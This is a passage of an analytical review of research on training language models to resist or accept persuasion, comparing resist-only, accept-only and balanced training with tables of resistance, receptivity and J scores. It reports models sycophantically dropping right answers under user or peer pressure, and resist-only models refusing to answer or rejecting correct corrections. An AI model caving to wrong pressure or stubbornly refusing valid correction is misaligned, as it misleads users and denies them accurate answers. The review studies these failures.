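Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (October 2024, revised 2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, or to do whichever was right in each case. They call training in both directions persuasion-balanced training. The models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, are old now, but the paper is still a good example because it gives resistance and receptivity separately for every model and kind of training.

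### Dialogue trees and preference pairs

The training data come from arguments between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B over trivia questions from TriviaQA. Both models first answer alone, because the second model usually copies the first if it can see the first answer. They then take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader has three prompts, with instructions to argue by logic, by emotion or by claiming expertise. The listener has two, one with instructions to agree where possible and the other with instructions never to change its answer. On its turn, a model writes a separate reply for each of its prompts, and each reply starts a new branch of the conversation, so each question produces a tree of replies. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

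Each reply y then gets a score:

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of the scores of all replies directly following y,

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, one model suggests Paul McCartney and the other insists, correctly, on Shirley Bassey. The second reply gets one point for itself and one for each of the two right answers that follow it, a total of 3.

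Two replies to the same message form a preference pair if their answers differ, and the higher-scoring reply is preferred. When the message argues for a wrong answer, the preferred reply usually rejects it. When the message argues for a right answer, the preferred reply should accept it, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A listener that accepts a right answer on the third turn ends the branch and scores 1. If it refuses, the other model can repeat the right answer in several replies on the fourth turn, and the refusal could score 2 or 3.

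Pairs that teach resistance were more common, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of them to balance the data. All three kinds of training used the same number of pairs and began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, followed by DPO. They chose the final checkpoint for the resist-only models by testing on resistance examples alone, so losing all receptivity would not have made a checkpoint less likely to be chosen.

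### The balanced test

In each of the test's 878 cases, one agent has given an answer and another argues for a different one. In half of the cases, the first agent is right and the persuader is wrong, and in the other half the reverse is true. The table gives the percentage of each half that ends with the right answer, and J (resistance plus receptivity, minus 100) in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Resistance | Receptivity | J |
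|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.28 | 65.60 | −9.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Accept-only | 20.88 | 62.57 | −16.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Resist-only | 64.69 | 22.40 | −12.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.00 | 59.23 | +12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.11 | 59.23 | −13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accept-only | 27.64 | 57.40 | −15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist-only | 54.67 | 19.44 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.73 | 60.21 | +21.9 |
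| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.52 | 61.50 | +16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Accept-only | 41.69 | 66.21 | +7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist-only | 50.72 | 13.67 | −35.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.41 | 68.72 | +49.1 |

Resist-only training doubled the 8B model's resistance but cut its receptivity to a third. Balanced training raised resistance even further and kept receptivity where it was. For Mistral, balanced training raised resistance by 28 points and lowered receptivity by only 6.

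J can fall below 0 partly because the questions are open-ended, and a refusal or a third answer counts as wrong in both halves of the test. The untrained 8B model's score of −13.7 therefore doesn't mean it prefers wrong peers to right ones. Refusals probably also help explain why resist-only training lowered even the 70B model's resistance.

### How the test mix decides the verdict

As in the accuracy identity, the score on this test is a weighted average of resistance and receptivity. The weights are the shares of wrong and right persuaders, so the same three versions of Llama-3.1-8B can score very differently when those shares change.

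| Share of wrong persuaders | Untrained | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.2% | 19.4% | 60.2% |
| 25% | 51.2% | 28.2% | 60.6% |
| 50% | 43.2% | 37.1% | 61.0% |
| 75% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 61.4% |
| 100% | 27.1% | 54.7% | 61.7% |

Resist-only training beats no training once more than about 59% of the persuaders are wrong. It would double accuracy in a test where all the persuaders are wrong, but it lowers accuracy by six points when half are wrong. For Mistral, the threshold is 52%, and above 76% the resist-only model also beats the one trained in both directions. An evaluator can therefore get almost any ranking of the Mistral models by choosing the proportion of wrong persuaders.

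In a real discussion, the mix of right and wrong persuaders also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If peers always contradict the first answer and are right whenever the model is wrong, the share of wrong persuaders equals the model's accuracy when it answers alone. The untrained 8B model is right on 61.6% of trivia questions, just above the crossover, so resist-only training should help slightly if that accuracy stayed the same. But the resist-only version is right on only 32.0% when it answers alone. With the rates in the table, it would finish at about 31%, compared with 39% for the untrained model.

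### Refusals that pass for resistance

That loss of accuracy also distorts a popular test of resistance. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked 1,000 trivia questions, replied to each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", and then asked for a final answer.

| Model | Training | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 53.53% | 31.87% | −21.67 |
| Mistral-7B | Resist-only | 38.63% | 37.80% | −0.83 |
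| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 50.03% | 47.40% | −2.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 61.60% | 34.40% | −27.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist-only | 32.03% | 29.10% | −2.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 54.70% | 52.43% | −2.27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 73.10% | 40.10% | −33.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist-only | 43.87% | 43.47% | −0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 73.17% | 73.40% | +0.23 |

Resist-only training took 29 points off the 70B model's accuracy before any challenge, although it almost eliminated harmful conformity by the measure in the last column. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that some resist-only runs produced a model that refused to answer. A refusal counts as wrong both before and after the challenge, so a model that refused every question would score zero in the last column, which is the best possible score.

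The balanced 70B model's near-zero result is much more convincing because it still had its full accuracy before the challenge. Balanced training lowered the 8B model's accuracy by about seven points before the challenge, and the last column doesn't show that loss either.

There are other reasons to doubt that this test measures persuasion. Accept-only training, which should make a model easier to sway, shrank the 70B model's drop from 33.0 points to 9.5 and the 8B model's from 27.2 to 5.1. The challenge proposes no answer, so the model has nothing to accept. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that how much a model may write before it answers affects the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues capped these replies at 80 tokens, roughly 60 words, so the untrained models might have dropped less with more room, although trivia questions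 probably leave little to work out.

### The misinformation test

FARM is a set of questions on which a persuader tries, over several rounds, to talk a model into a belief that is always false. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded using logical arguments, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Model | Untrained | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.0% | 68.5% | 17.1% | 41.8% |
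| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 57.5% | 29.9% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60.8% | 85.8% | 15.1% | 22.7% |

Resist-only training scores best for all three models, which is expected when no persuader in the test argues for the correct answer. A model that refuses to answer also doesn't adopt the false belief, so refusals may explain some of resist-only training's lead.

Balanced training helped the 70B model a great deal, but it lowered the persuader's average success rate against Mistral by only two points. On TruthfulQA, one of the four sets, it made the smaller models easier to mislead. The persuader's success rate there rose from 31% to 55% against Mistral and from 33% to 45% against the 8B model, although the 8B figure varies widely between training runs. Against the 8B model, emotional appeals and claims of expertise succeeded about as often on average as logical arguments, at about 48% before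 balanced training and 32% after it.

### Strong and weak partners

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had the 70B model discuss trivia questions with an untrained 8B model. Both models answered alone first. The model that spoke first was then the first to respond to its partner's answer, so it was also the first to be swayed. With two untrained models, accuracy after discussion was 8.7 points lower when the 70B model spoke first. This gap was 82% of the initial difference in accuracy between the models, so the stronger model fell most of the way to the weaker one's level. When the 70B model had balanced training, the gap was only 18% of that difference, and average accuracy over both orders rose from 71.7% to about 74%. The resist-only 70B model disagreed constantly, sometimes refused to answer, and lowered its partner's accuracy.

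They repeated the experiment on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning.

| 70B model | First speaker | 70B alone | 70B after discussion | 8B alone | 8B after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8B | 74.5% | 78.2% | 68.0% | 78.7% |
| Untrained | 70B | 73.2% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Balanced | 8B | 73.2% | 77.6% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
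| Balanced | 70B | 74.5% | 78.6% | 68.0% | 78.3% |

Balanced training made no real difference when the 8B model spoke first. The whole benefit came when the 70B model spoke first, where the balanced 70B model improved from 74.5% to 78.6%. A model that never changed its answer would have stayed at 74.5%, so stubbornness can't explain the gain. At least four questions in a hundred went from wrong to right, either because the 8B model corrected the 70B model or because the 70B model found its own mistake on a second attempt. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had no control in which the 70B model made a second attempt without a peer.

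### What predicts a switch

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested what predicts whether the balanced 8B model switches answers. They took cases in which it either repeated the challenged answer or adopted the persuader's, and fitted a logistic regression with six features: how much the untrained model's answers varied across repeated attempts, the probability the model gave to each of the two answers, how confident each message sounded, and whether the persuader was right. The regression correctly predicted 96.4% of the choices. With only the two probabilities, it still predicted 95.9%.

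Neither the confidence of the messages nor the correctness of the persuader's answer added anything significant. The model seems to pick whichever answer it assigns a higher probability, which works to the extent that probable answers are right. This selectivity would depend on knowledge of the subject rather than on weighing arguments, much as Hu's account of self-knowledge predicts.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that balanced training teaches the model this rule. However, they fitted the regression only to the trained model, and the untrained model may already follow the same rule, though less reliably. If they computed the probabilities from a prompt that included the persuader's message, the regression would also be close to circular, because it would predict the model's answer from how likely the model was to give it.

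### Whose answer was under attack

In the balanced test, the challenged answer comes from a stored dialogue, not from the model being tested. Every model therefore faces the same cases, but receptivity no longer measures whether a model will give up its own wrong answer. The 70B model may well know the answer to a question that Mistral-7B got wrong, so when it "accepts" the correction, it may just be giving the answer it would have given alone.

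A model that ignored the whole conversation and answered from memory would have resistance and receptivity both equal to its accuracy when answering alone. Given the untrained models' accuracy in the "Are you sure?" test, its J would be +7 for Mistral, +23 for the 8B model and +46 for the 70B model. The balanced versions actually scored +12, +22 and +49.

The match is partly luck. The two tests use different questions, and those in the balanced test are probably harder because the models that wrote the dialogues disagreed about them. The balanced 8B model was also less accurate than the untrained one when answering alone, and the same calculation using the balanced model's accuracy gives only +9. Still, a model can get a high J on this test without using anything the other speakers say.

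### Seeds and familiar persuaders

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds and published the standard deviations, so we can compare the effects with the variation between runs. If each run counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the balanced 8B model's J is roughly +6 to +38, well above its untrained value of −13.7. For the 70B model, the interval is +36 to +63, compared with +16 before training. Mistral's interval of −8 to +33 barely excludes its starting value of −9, and its loss of receptivity could be between zero and about 20 points.

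The resist-only results are less stable. The 70B version's accuracy has a standard deviation of 28 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed while others did not. For the 8B version, the interval for J runs from −44 to −8 and includes the untrained value. The 8B model clearly lost receptivity (19.4% ± 2 points), but the data don't establish that resist-only training also made it less selective.

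Stengel-Eskin and colleagues made the test dialogues with the same procedure as the training data. The questions were new to the trained models, but the arguments came from the same prompts and the same two persuader models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Balanced training might have partly taught a model to recognise how those two sound when they are wrong.

A later re-test gives some reason to worry about this. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested the released balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B on harder problems, mostly requiring several steps of reasoning. They showed it the untrained model's first answer and a counter-argument written by Gemini-3.8-flash or Claude-Haiku-4.5. Its resistance was 15.1 points higher than the untrained model's (38.7% against 23.6%), and its receptivity was 14.7 points lower (69.5% against 84.2%). J went from +7.8 to +8.2, with an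 interval for the change of about −5 to +6.

On these problems, balanced training produced the pattern of stubbornness it was meant to prevent. The re-test changed the persuaders, the subjects and the type of question at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. A model that has learned to pick the more probable of two short trivia answers may be unable to judge what is probable in a long calculation.

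### Later methods that train both directions

Training models only to resist is still common. The fine-tuning template in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) has the model name the persuasion tactic, explain that rhetoric doesn't change the facts, and keep its right answer. A model could fit such examples by treating every argument as a trick. This risk applies to current systems too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that methods for reducing sycophancy also make models less willing to adopt an answer from a source described as reliable. Among frontier models, the two reductions correlate at 0.87.

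*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) compares resist-only DPO with Holistic DPO, which trains in both directions. In the tests, a persuader challenged the model's own first answer over three turns, arguing for the right answer if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong answer if it was right. Challenging the model's own answer avoids the main weakness of the balanced test. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro and on SALAD-Bench, a set of safety questions on which the right answer is the safe one.

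| Questions | Training | Right alone | Resistance | Receptivity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | None | 37.4% | 3.4% | 98.7% | +2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Resist-only | 36.5% | 93.4% | 14.4% | +7.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Both directions | 37.5% | 26.5% | 89.4% | +15.9 |
| SALAD-Bench | None | 72.0% | 5.8% | 71.7% | −22.5 |
| SALAD-Bench | Resist-only | 90.0% | 99.3% | 1.2% | +0.6 |
| SALAD-Bench | Both directions | 89.0% | 86.0% | 70.3% | +56.4 |

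On MMLU-Pro, accuracy when the model answered alone hardly changed, so it does not confound the comparison. Resist-only training almost entirely just made the model more reluctant to change its answers, with c rising from −2.0 to +1.3 while d′ stayed at about 0.4. Training in both directions raised d′ to 0.6, a real but modest gain, but the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers.

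The SALAD-Bench result looks far better but is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. Some of that rise comes from better first answers, because with the old first answers and the new resistance, accuracy would have been about 62%. The receptivity of 70.3% is based on only about 52 questions that the trained model first got wrong. Since the right answer is always the safe one, a model could do well in both directions by learning to choose the safest option, whatever the persuader argues.

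*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses GRPO with one reward for holding a position under pressure and another for following the evidence in the prompt. Each group of replies covers three levels of pressure and two opposite pieces of evidence, so a model that always gives the same answer can't earn full reward.

Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, Self-Disagreement, needs no outside persuader. The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer without knowing which answer is right. It then judges whether the counter-argument reaches the right answer before giving its final answer. GRPO rewards correct first answers, judgments and final answers, with equal penalties for abandoning a correct answer and for rejecting a correct challenge.

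Abbasloo and Cheng saved the untrained model's first answers and the counter-arguments from 17 challengers, then tested every version of the model on these same texts. One version had been trained on the same questions with a reward for correctness but no counter-arguments, so it serves as a peer-free training control.

| Model | Training | Resistance | Receptivity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.4% | 84.0% | +37.4 |
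| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 51.7% | 85.1% | +36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | +47.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.8% | 93.2% | +18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Correctness only | 22.3% | 94.6% | +16.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% | +52.4 |

Training for correctness alone changed neither rate much, so better knowledge of the subject probably doesn't explain the gains. But Self-Disagreement made both models more reluctant to change their answers as well as more selective about when to do so, and it lowered receptivity by 26 points in Qwen and 30 in Gemma.

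To check whether the gain came only from reluctance to switch, Abbasloo and Cheng biased the untrained Gemma towards keeping its answer until it switched as rarely as the trained version. On a wider set of benchmarks, the trained version's J was still about 21 points higher against Gemini's arguments and 14 points higher against Claude's. Because the two versions switched equally often, this is good evidence that the trained version was better at judging which answers to change.

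They also quadrupled the penalty for stubbornness when training Qwen. Receptivity rose from 58.3% to 64.8%, resistance fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, and J changed by only about one point. The size of the penalty seems to determine how reluctant the model is to change its answer, without making it much more selective. A developer who finds a trained model too stubborn can therefore probably recover some receptivity by raising the penalty, but the model will lose some resistance.

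## Testing with persuaders and pressure the training never used

Balanced training made Llama-3.1-8B look selective when its training persuaders argued with it, but merely reluctant to change its answers when Gemini and Claude did. Any comparison that uses the training persuaders is open to the same doubt, because a model can do well at both resisting wrong arguments and accepting correct ones by learning something about the persuaders' script. Testing with a held-out persuader, a source of arguments or pressure that played no part in training, can show whether the model did this.

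### What a model can learn instead of judgement

A model may learn how the training persuader sounds when it is wrong. Suppose one language model wrote all the training arguments and hedges more when defending a false answer. The trained model can then spot false arguments, but only from that writer. The evaluator can check for this by having the familiar writer and a new one argue both sides of the same questions. If J rises by 30 points against the familiar writer and by 5 against the new one, most of the gain came from recognising the familiar writer's habits. If resistance falls back and receptivity recovers against the new writer, the model probably learned to distrust the familiar writer whatever it argued for.

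The test has to run both the trained and untrained checkpoints against the new writer, because that writer may be less persuasive than the one used in training. If the trained checkpoint's resistance is 80% and the untrained checkpoint's is 75%, the gain is only five points.

The training data also teach a model how often its peers are wrong. Let w be the share of training cases in which the peers who contradict the model are wrong. In signal detection theory, a learner that cannot improve its d′ earns the most reward by moving its threshold to

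c = ln(w ÷ (1 − w)) ÷ d′.

The table shows what this does to a learner with a d′ of 1.

| Wrong peers in training | c | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 18.8% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 80% | +1.39 | 97.0% | 18.8% |

The learner is equally good at telling right peers from wrong ones in all three rows. In the last row it looks extremely stubborn, although it has done exactly what its training rewarded. This can easily happen by accident. If scripted peers always contradict the model, then the more accurate the model is, the more often they are wrong.

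The direct test is to train several copies of the model with different shares of wrong peers, then give them all the same balanced test. If bias (c) changes with the share while sensitivity (d′) stays the same, the copies learned how often peers were wrong in training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' resist-only, balanced and accept-only models are an extreme version of this comparison.

An easier test is to tell the model how reliable its peers are. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes an experiment on four frontier models in which the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source and said the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the answer more often when the stated reliability was higher. A trained checkpoint should still do this. If it rejects a source described as right 90% of the time as often as one described as right 20% of the time, it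 has probably learned a fixed expectation of how reliable peers are.

#### When the script gives the answer away

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four small open-weight models to keep right answers when a user objects, to correct wrong answers when shown evidence, or to do both. In their test, every objection names a wrong answer and adds "Are you sure?", and every piece of evidence supports the right answer and follows the words "Here is a reference note". If the training examples share this pattern, a model can succeed by ignoring every objection and trusting anything labelled as a note. The study did not test false evidence, so its results cannot rule out this shortcut.

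Training in both directions still improved one behaviour at the expense of the other in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, so the models did not make full use of the cue, if they used it at all. Ma and colleagues also presented the same evidence as the user's own claim, starting with "I think". After Llama-3.1-8B was trained to resist objections, the share of its algebra mistakes that it corrected fell by 18.3 percentage points when it saw a reference note and by 53.2 points when the same text began with "I think". The objections also begin with "I think", so the model may have learned to reject claims that begin that way. On a fact-checking dataset the two drops were similar (53.7 and 48.9 points), so the phrase can't be the whole explanation.

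An evaluator can test whether the model responds to a message's format or its correctness by writing correct and incorrect versions of both notes and objections for the same questions. If the model accepts incorrect notes as readily as correct ones, and rejects correct objections as often as incorrect ones, it is responding to the format.

The evaluator can also look for such cues before training anything, by fitting a simple word-count classifier to predict whether a peer is right from the peer's message alone, without the question. If the classifier does better than chance on new questions, the script probably contains a cue that a language model could also find. Such cues often arise when a script takes its right arguments from a textbook solution and its wrong ones from a language model.

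### Changing one factor at a time

A more informative design than the re-test with Gemini and Claude starts from the training conditions and changes one factor per test.

| Factor | Example of training condition | Example of held-out condition | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the arguments | The training persuader | A model from another developer | Question, answer argued for, length |
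| Type of pressure | An answer with reasons | A bare answer, stated certainty, a repeated challenge | Question and number of peers |
| Wording | The training templates | New paraphrases | Type of pressure and meaning |
| Subject | Trivia | Algebra | Persuader and answer format |
| Answer format | A letter | A free reply or yes/no | Question and pressure |

Each held-out persuader has to argue for both right and wrong answers. The evaluator should assign the side, because a persuader that chooses its own will mostly defend answers it believes, and will probably defend them better. Both sides should have the same instructions, length limit and number of reasons, and the persuader should not be told which side is right. A repeated challenge such as "Are you sure?" doesn't argue for any answer, but the evaluator can still use it after both right and wrong answers and compare how often the model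 changes each.

Ma and colleagues happened to change the writer for one of their datasets, TruthfulQA. A language model that had been given the right answer wrote the training notes, and the team later replaced them in the test with notes grounded in Wikipedia. With the new notes, all four models corrected more of their mistakes after training on evidence alone than before it, by 2.4 to 16.2 points. Recognising the first writer's style therefore can't explain the whole gain. But the new notes also always supported the right answer, so the models may only have learned to follow notes.

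#### Stubbornness transfers too

A model that resists every new persuader may still be stubborn, because a model that seldom changes its answer will resist new persuaders as well as old ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* is a clear example, although it altered the models directly instead of training them. The researchers identified the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that contribute most to giving in to users, excluded those needed for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of the remaining weights to zero. They chose these weights using only examples in which a user talked the model out of a right answer.

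They then tested the altered models on new questions, a dataset they had not used, new phrasings and new kinds of influence, such as objections with a rationale. The models gave in less often across these tests and performed almost as before on unrelated tasks, which is excellent generalisation by the usual standard. But when an expert, a reference work or a tool pointed to the right answer, the models also corrected fewer of their mistakes, a problem that the tests without correct sources did not reveal.

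The same link appears across unaltered models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a reliable source's in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong.

### SycoLens and the type of pressure

Huang and Zhang built SycoLens to measure how much each of these choices matters. It replays a fixed transcript containing a question, the model's earlier answer, one line of pressure from a user, and a request for a final answer. The control deletes only the line of pressure, so any difference beyond chance in how often the answer changes comes from that line. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum.

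Their main set of questions is 240 one-sentence moral stories, which the model must judge "wrong" or "acceptable". In some lines of pressure, the user asserts the opposite verdict, for example by saying they are fairly confident the action was wrong. In others, the user only challenges the model, as in "I don't think your answer is right." The table shows how many percentage points each line added to the rate at which four of the models changed their answers.

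| Model | Opposite verdict, fairly confident | Challenge only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Of these models, GPT-5-mini is the easiest to sway with an opinion but one of the hardest to sway with a challenge. Across ten of the eleven models, rankings had a mean correlation of 0.82 between different opinion lines and 0.88 between different challenges. The mean correlation between opinion-line and challenge rankings was −0.01 (95% interval −0.06 to +0.21). When Huang and Zhang repeated the experiment with 80 new stories and paraphrased lines, opinions and challenges still produced different rankings.

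These are differences between models, not effects of training, but they make it unsafe to assume that a checkpoint trained to resist stated answers will also resist a bare challenge, or the reverse.

#### Certainty, wording and format

More stated certainty does not always mean more pressure. On the stories tested with all three levels, the user's effect on Sonnet 5 grew as stated certainty rose from hesitant to fairly confident to certain (18.5, 25.8 and 31.2 points), while the effect on Haiku 4.5 shrank (35.6, 14.4 and 10.8). The effect on GPT-5-mini was largest at the middle level. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, peers became slightly less persuasive when they claimed absolute certainty. An evaluator should therefore test several levels of certainty and not assume the highest is the hardest to resist.

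Wording mattered much more for challenges than for opinions. Rewording the fairly confident opinion changed its effect by at most one point for eight of ten models, while rewording the challenge changed Sonnet 5's result by 20 points. A test of transfer to new challenges needs several paraphrases, since with only one, the same training could look like a success or a failure depending on the wording.

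The answer format can also create or hide an effect. When the models had to answer yes or no, the effect of the challenge on Haiku 4.5 fell from 21.7 points to 4.2. The mean correlation between opinions and challenges rose to 0.65, so the near-zero correlation holds only for free replies. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because pressure pushed several models towards the word "no" regardless of the question. The correlation was 0.34 when only the phrasing in which a changed verdict requires a "yes" was used. If the held-out format is yes/no, the evaluator should ask each question in both directions, such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it acceptable?", and report the results separately.

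#### Near the point of indecision

Before applying any pressure, Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict on every story 21 times. An opinion moved the final answer 39.7 points more on stories where at least four of the 21 verdicts disagreed with the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. The difference for a challenge was 36.5 points. Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten least settled stories, compared with 25.5 points overall. Settled stories still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most, because there were so many of them.

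If the model is surer of its answers in a held-out subject than in the training subjects, it will switch less there, and the evaluator may mistake this for successful transfer. Training that makes a model more decisive would also reduce switching without improving its judgement of peers. The evaluator can account for both effects by grouping questions by how consistently the model answers them alone, as with gains in accuracy.

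Even among unsettled questions, the subject affects how far an opinion moves a model. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5-mini 61 points less on arithmetic problems than on moral stories, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 65 points less, but Haiku 4.5 moved about 70 points on almost all the arithmetic problems. The moral stories have no answer key, so a change there doesn't count as harmful or beneficial. Only the arithmetic problems can show whether a model changes its mind for the better.

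#### What carries over from users to peers

All the pressure in SycoLens comes from a user. The same design works for peers, since an evaluator can just as easily delete a peer's message and keep the rest of the transcript. A peer who states an answer resembles the user with an opinion, and an agent assigned to criticise others resembles the user who only objects. The effect sizes and model rankings may well differ with peers.

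Some evidence suggests that the underlying behaviour is shared across sources of pressure. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, the same false claim swayed frontier models whether it came from the user, someone the user had spoken to, an expert or several independent sources. The expert and the independent sources swayed them more than the user did, and the person the user had spoken to swayed them less. A single peer with no credentials is perhaps most like that person, and a unanimous group most like the independent sources.

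The effect also doesn't seem to require a desire to please the user. When the researchers told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, the user's false belief influenced them about as much as when the user would see it. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who the audience was. So user tests are a reasonable place to look for problems, but any claim about how a model responds to peers still has to be tested with peers.

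### A training method tested on unseen pressure

*Pressure, What Pressure?* goes further than most training studies in testing pressure absent from its training. The training set covers 800 questions on mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each question has two short pieces of evidence supporting opposite positions. The user always argues for the first position, speaking as a student, a professional or a Nobel laureate, so the evidence backs the user in half of the cases and contradicts the user in the other half.

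The team first recorded how the model answered with each piece of evidence and no pressure. They fine-tuned it on those replies, then applied GRPO with a reward of

R = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g

on factual questions. A small classifier, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, supplies most of the terms:

- R_p (pressure resistance) is high when the reply doesn't contradict the unpressured one.
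- R_c (context fidelity) is high when the unpressured reply implies the new one.
- R_pos (position consistency) rewards following the evidence when it contradicts the user.
- R_g (agreement) penalises hedging and agreeing with the user's position.
- R_q (factual correctness) uses the same formula as R_c.

Even the correctness term compares the reply with the reply the model gives without pressure, not with an answer key. The agreement penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user, which could train a model to discount what users say in general.

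#### Results on unseen pressure

The team tested five models on SycophancyEval, a public set of sycophancy tests. In the answer-priming test, the prompt suggests a wrong answer along with the question. In the follow-up test, a user asks "Are you sure?" after the model answers. The table shows how often each model gave in.

| Model | Priming, before | Priming, after | Follow-up, before | Follow-up, after |
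|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.1% | 61.2% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% | 64.1% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 53.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.8% | 58.9% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The priming rates fell by 15.9 to 16.9 points and the follow-up capitulation rates by 0 to 4.3. The follow-up drops were small because the models almost never gave in to the follow-up question even before training. In relative terms, the follow-up rates fell by 60% to 75% wherever they started above zero, while the priming rates fell by only about a fifth. With 200 questions per test, the priming drops are clearly larger than chance would explain, but only the two largest follow-up drops are, and only barely.

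The priming result also calls for caution. The study doesn't report the error rate for the same questions without a suggestion, so some of the remaining 53% to 64% may be mistakes the models would make anyway. Some replies may also be missing from the count, because shares of 200 questions would be multiples of half a percentage point, and the reported rates are not, except for Llama-3.1's.

Priming also differs from conformity because the model has not yet answered, so a model that resists priming may still conform in a debate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found only a moderate correlation (0.49) between frontier models' tendency to adopt a wrong answer supplied with the question and their tendency to adopt it after they had answered.

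#### The emotional exception

A second test put the pressure inside a story. In 200 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the user mentioned an expert's view, the agreement of everyone in a group, or a personal investment in the answer, such as having argued for it for three years. Training made the replies more stable for every combination of pressure and question type except personal investment in a matter of opinion, where the model kept its position in 93.4% of cases before training and 93.1% afterwards.

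The team suggests that the reward targets claims of authority and so misses appeals to emotion. That is plausible, but emotional pressure did have less effect on factual questions after training. The exception is also tiny, and is best read as no measurable improvement. The score for drift under pressure rose from 0.0698 to 0.0706, an increase of about 0.001, although the appendix text gives the increase as 0.008.

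Under group agreement, the condition closest to peer pressure, the score improved from 94.7% to 97.1% on factual questions and from 90.8% to 94.1% on opinions. If the prompts were divided evenly, each figure is based on about 33 prompts, so each gain amounts to roughly one prompt.

#### Whether the model still accepts correction

The study did not test whether the model would accept a right answer after starting from a wrong one. The suggestions in answer priming are always wrong, so a model that ignored every suggestion would get the best possible score. The training doesn't teach the model to accept corrections either, because the reward lowers the score of a reply that contradicts the unpressured reply, even if the unpressured reply was wrong.

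The nearest substitute is the study's measure of whether opposite evidence leads to opposite replies, which rose from 0.30 to 0.42 for Llama-3.1 on factual questions. This would at least rule out a model that repeats one position regardless of the evidence. But the main text defines the measure as an average probability of contradiction, while the appendix defines it as a correlation. One reported value is −0.78, and a probability can't be negative. The paper is also inconsistent about its score for faithfulness to the evidence. A higher value is better according to the main text but indicates less sensitivity to the evidence according to the appendix.

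When the evidence supported the user, Llama-3.1 kept the position it took without pressure in 97.9% of factual cases before training and 98.4% afterwards, so the agreement penalty did not make it contradict these users. This is mildly reassuring, but the model would have agreed with them anyway, so the result doesn't show whether it accepts corrections. To test that, an evaluator could take questions that the model gets wrong on its own both before and after training, and have the same students, professionals and laureates suggest the right answer.

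## Testing in mixed-model groups and with adversarial peers

The easiest test to run after training is a debate between copies of the trained model, since it needs no other models. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, and training changes the models presenting the arguments as well as the model responding to them.

### Why copies make a weak test

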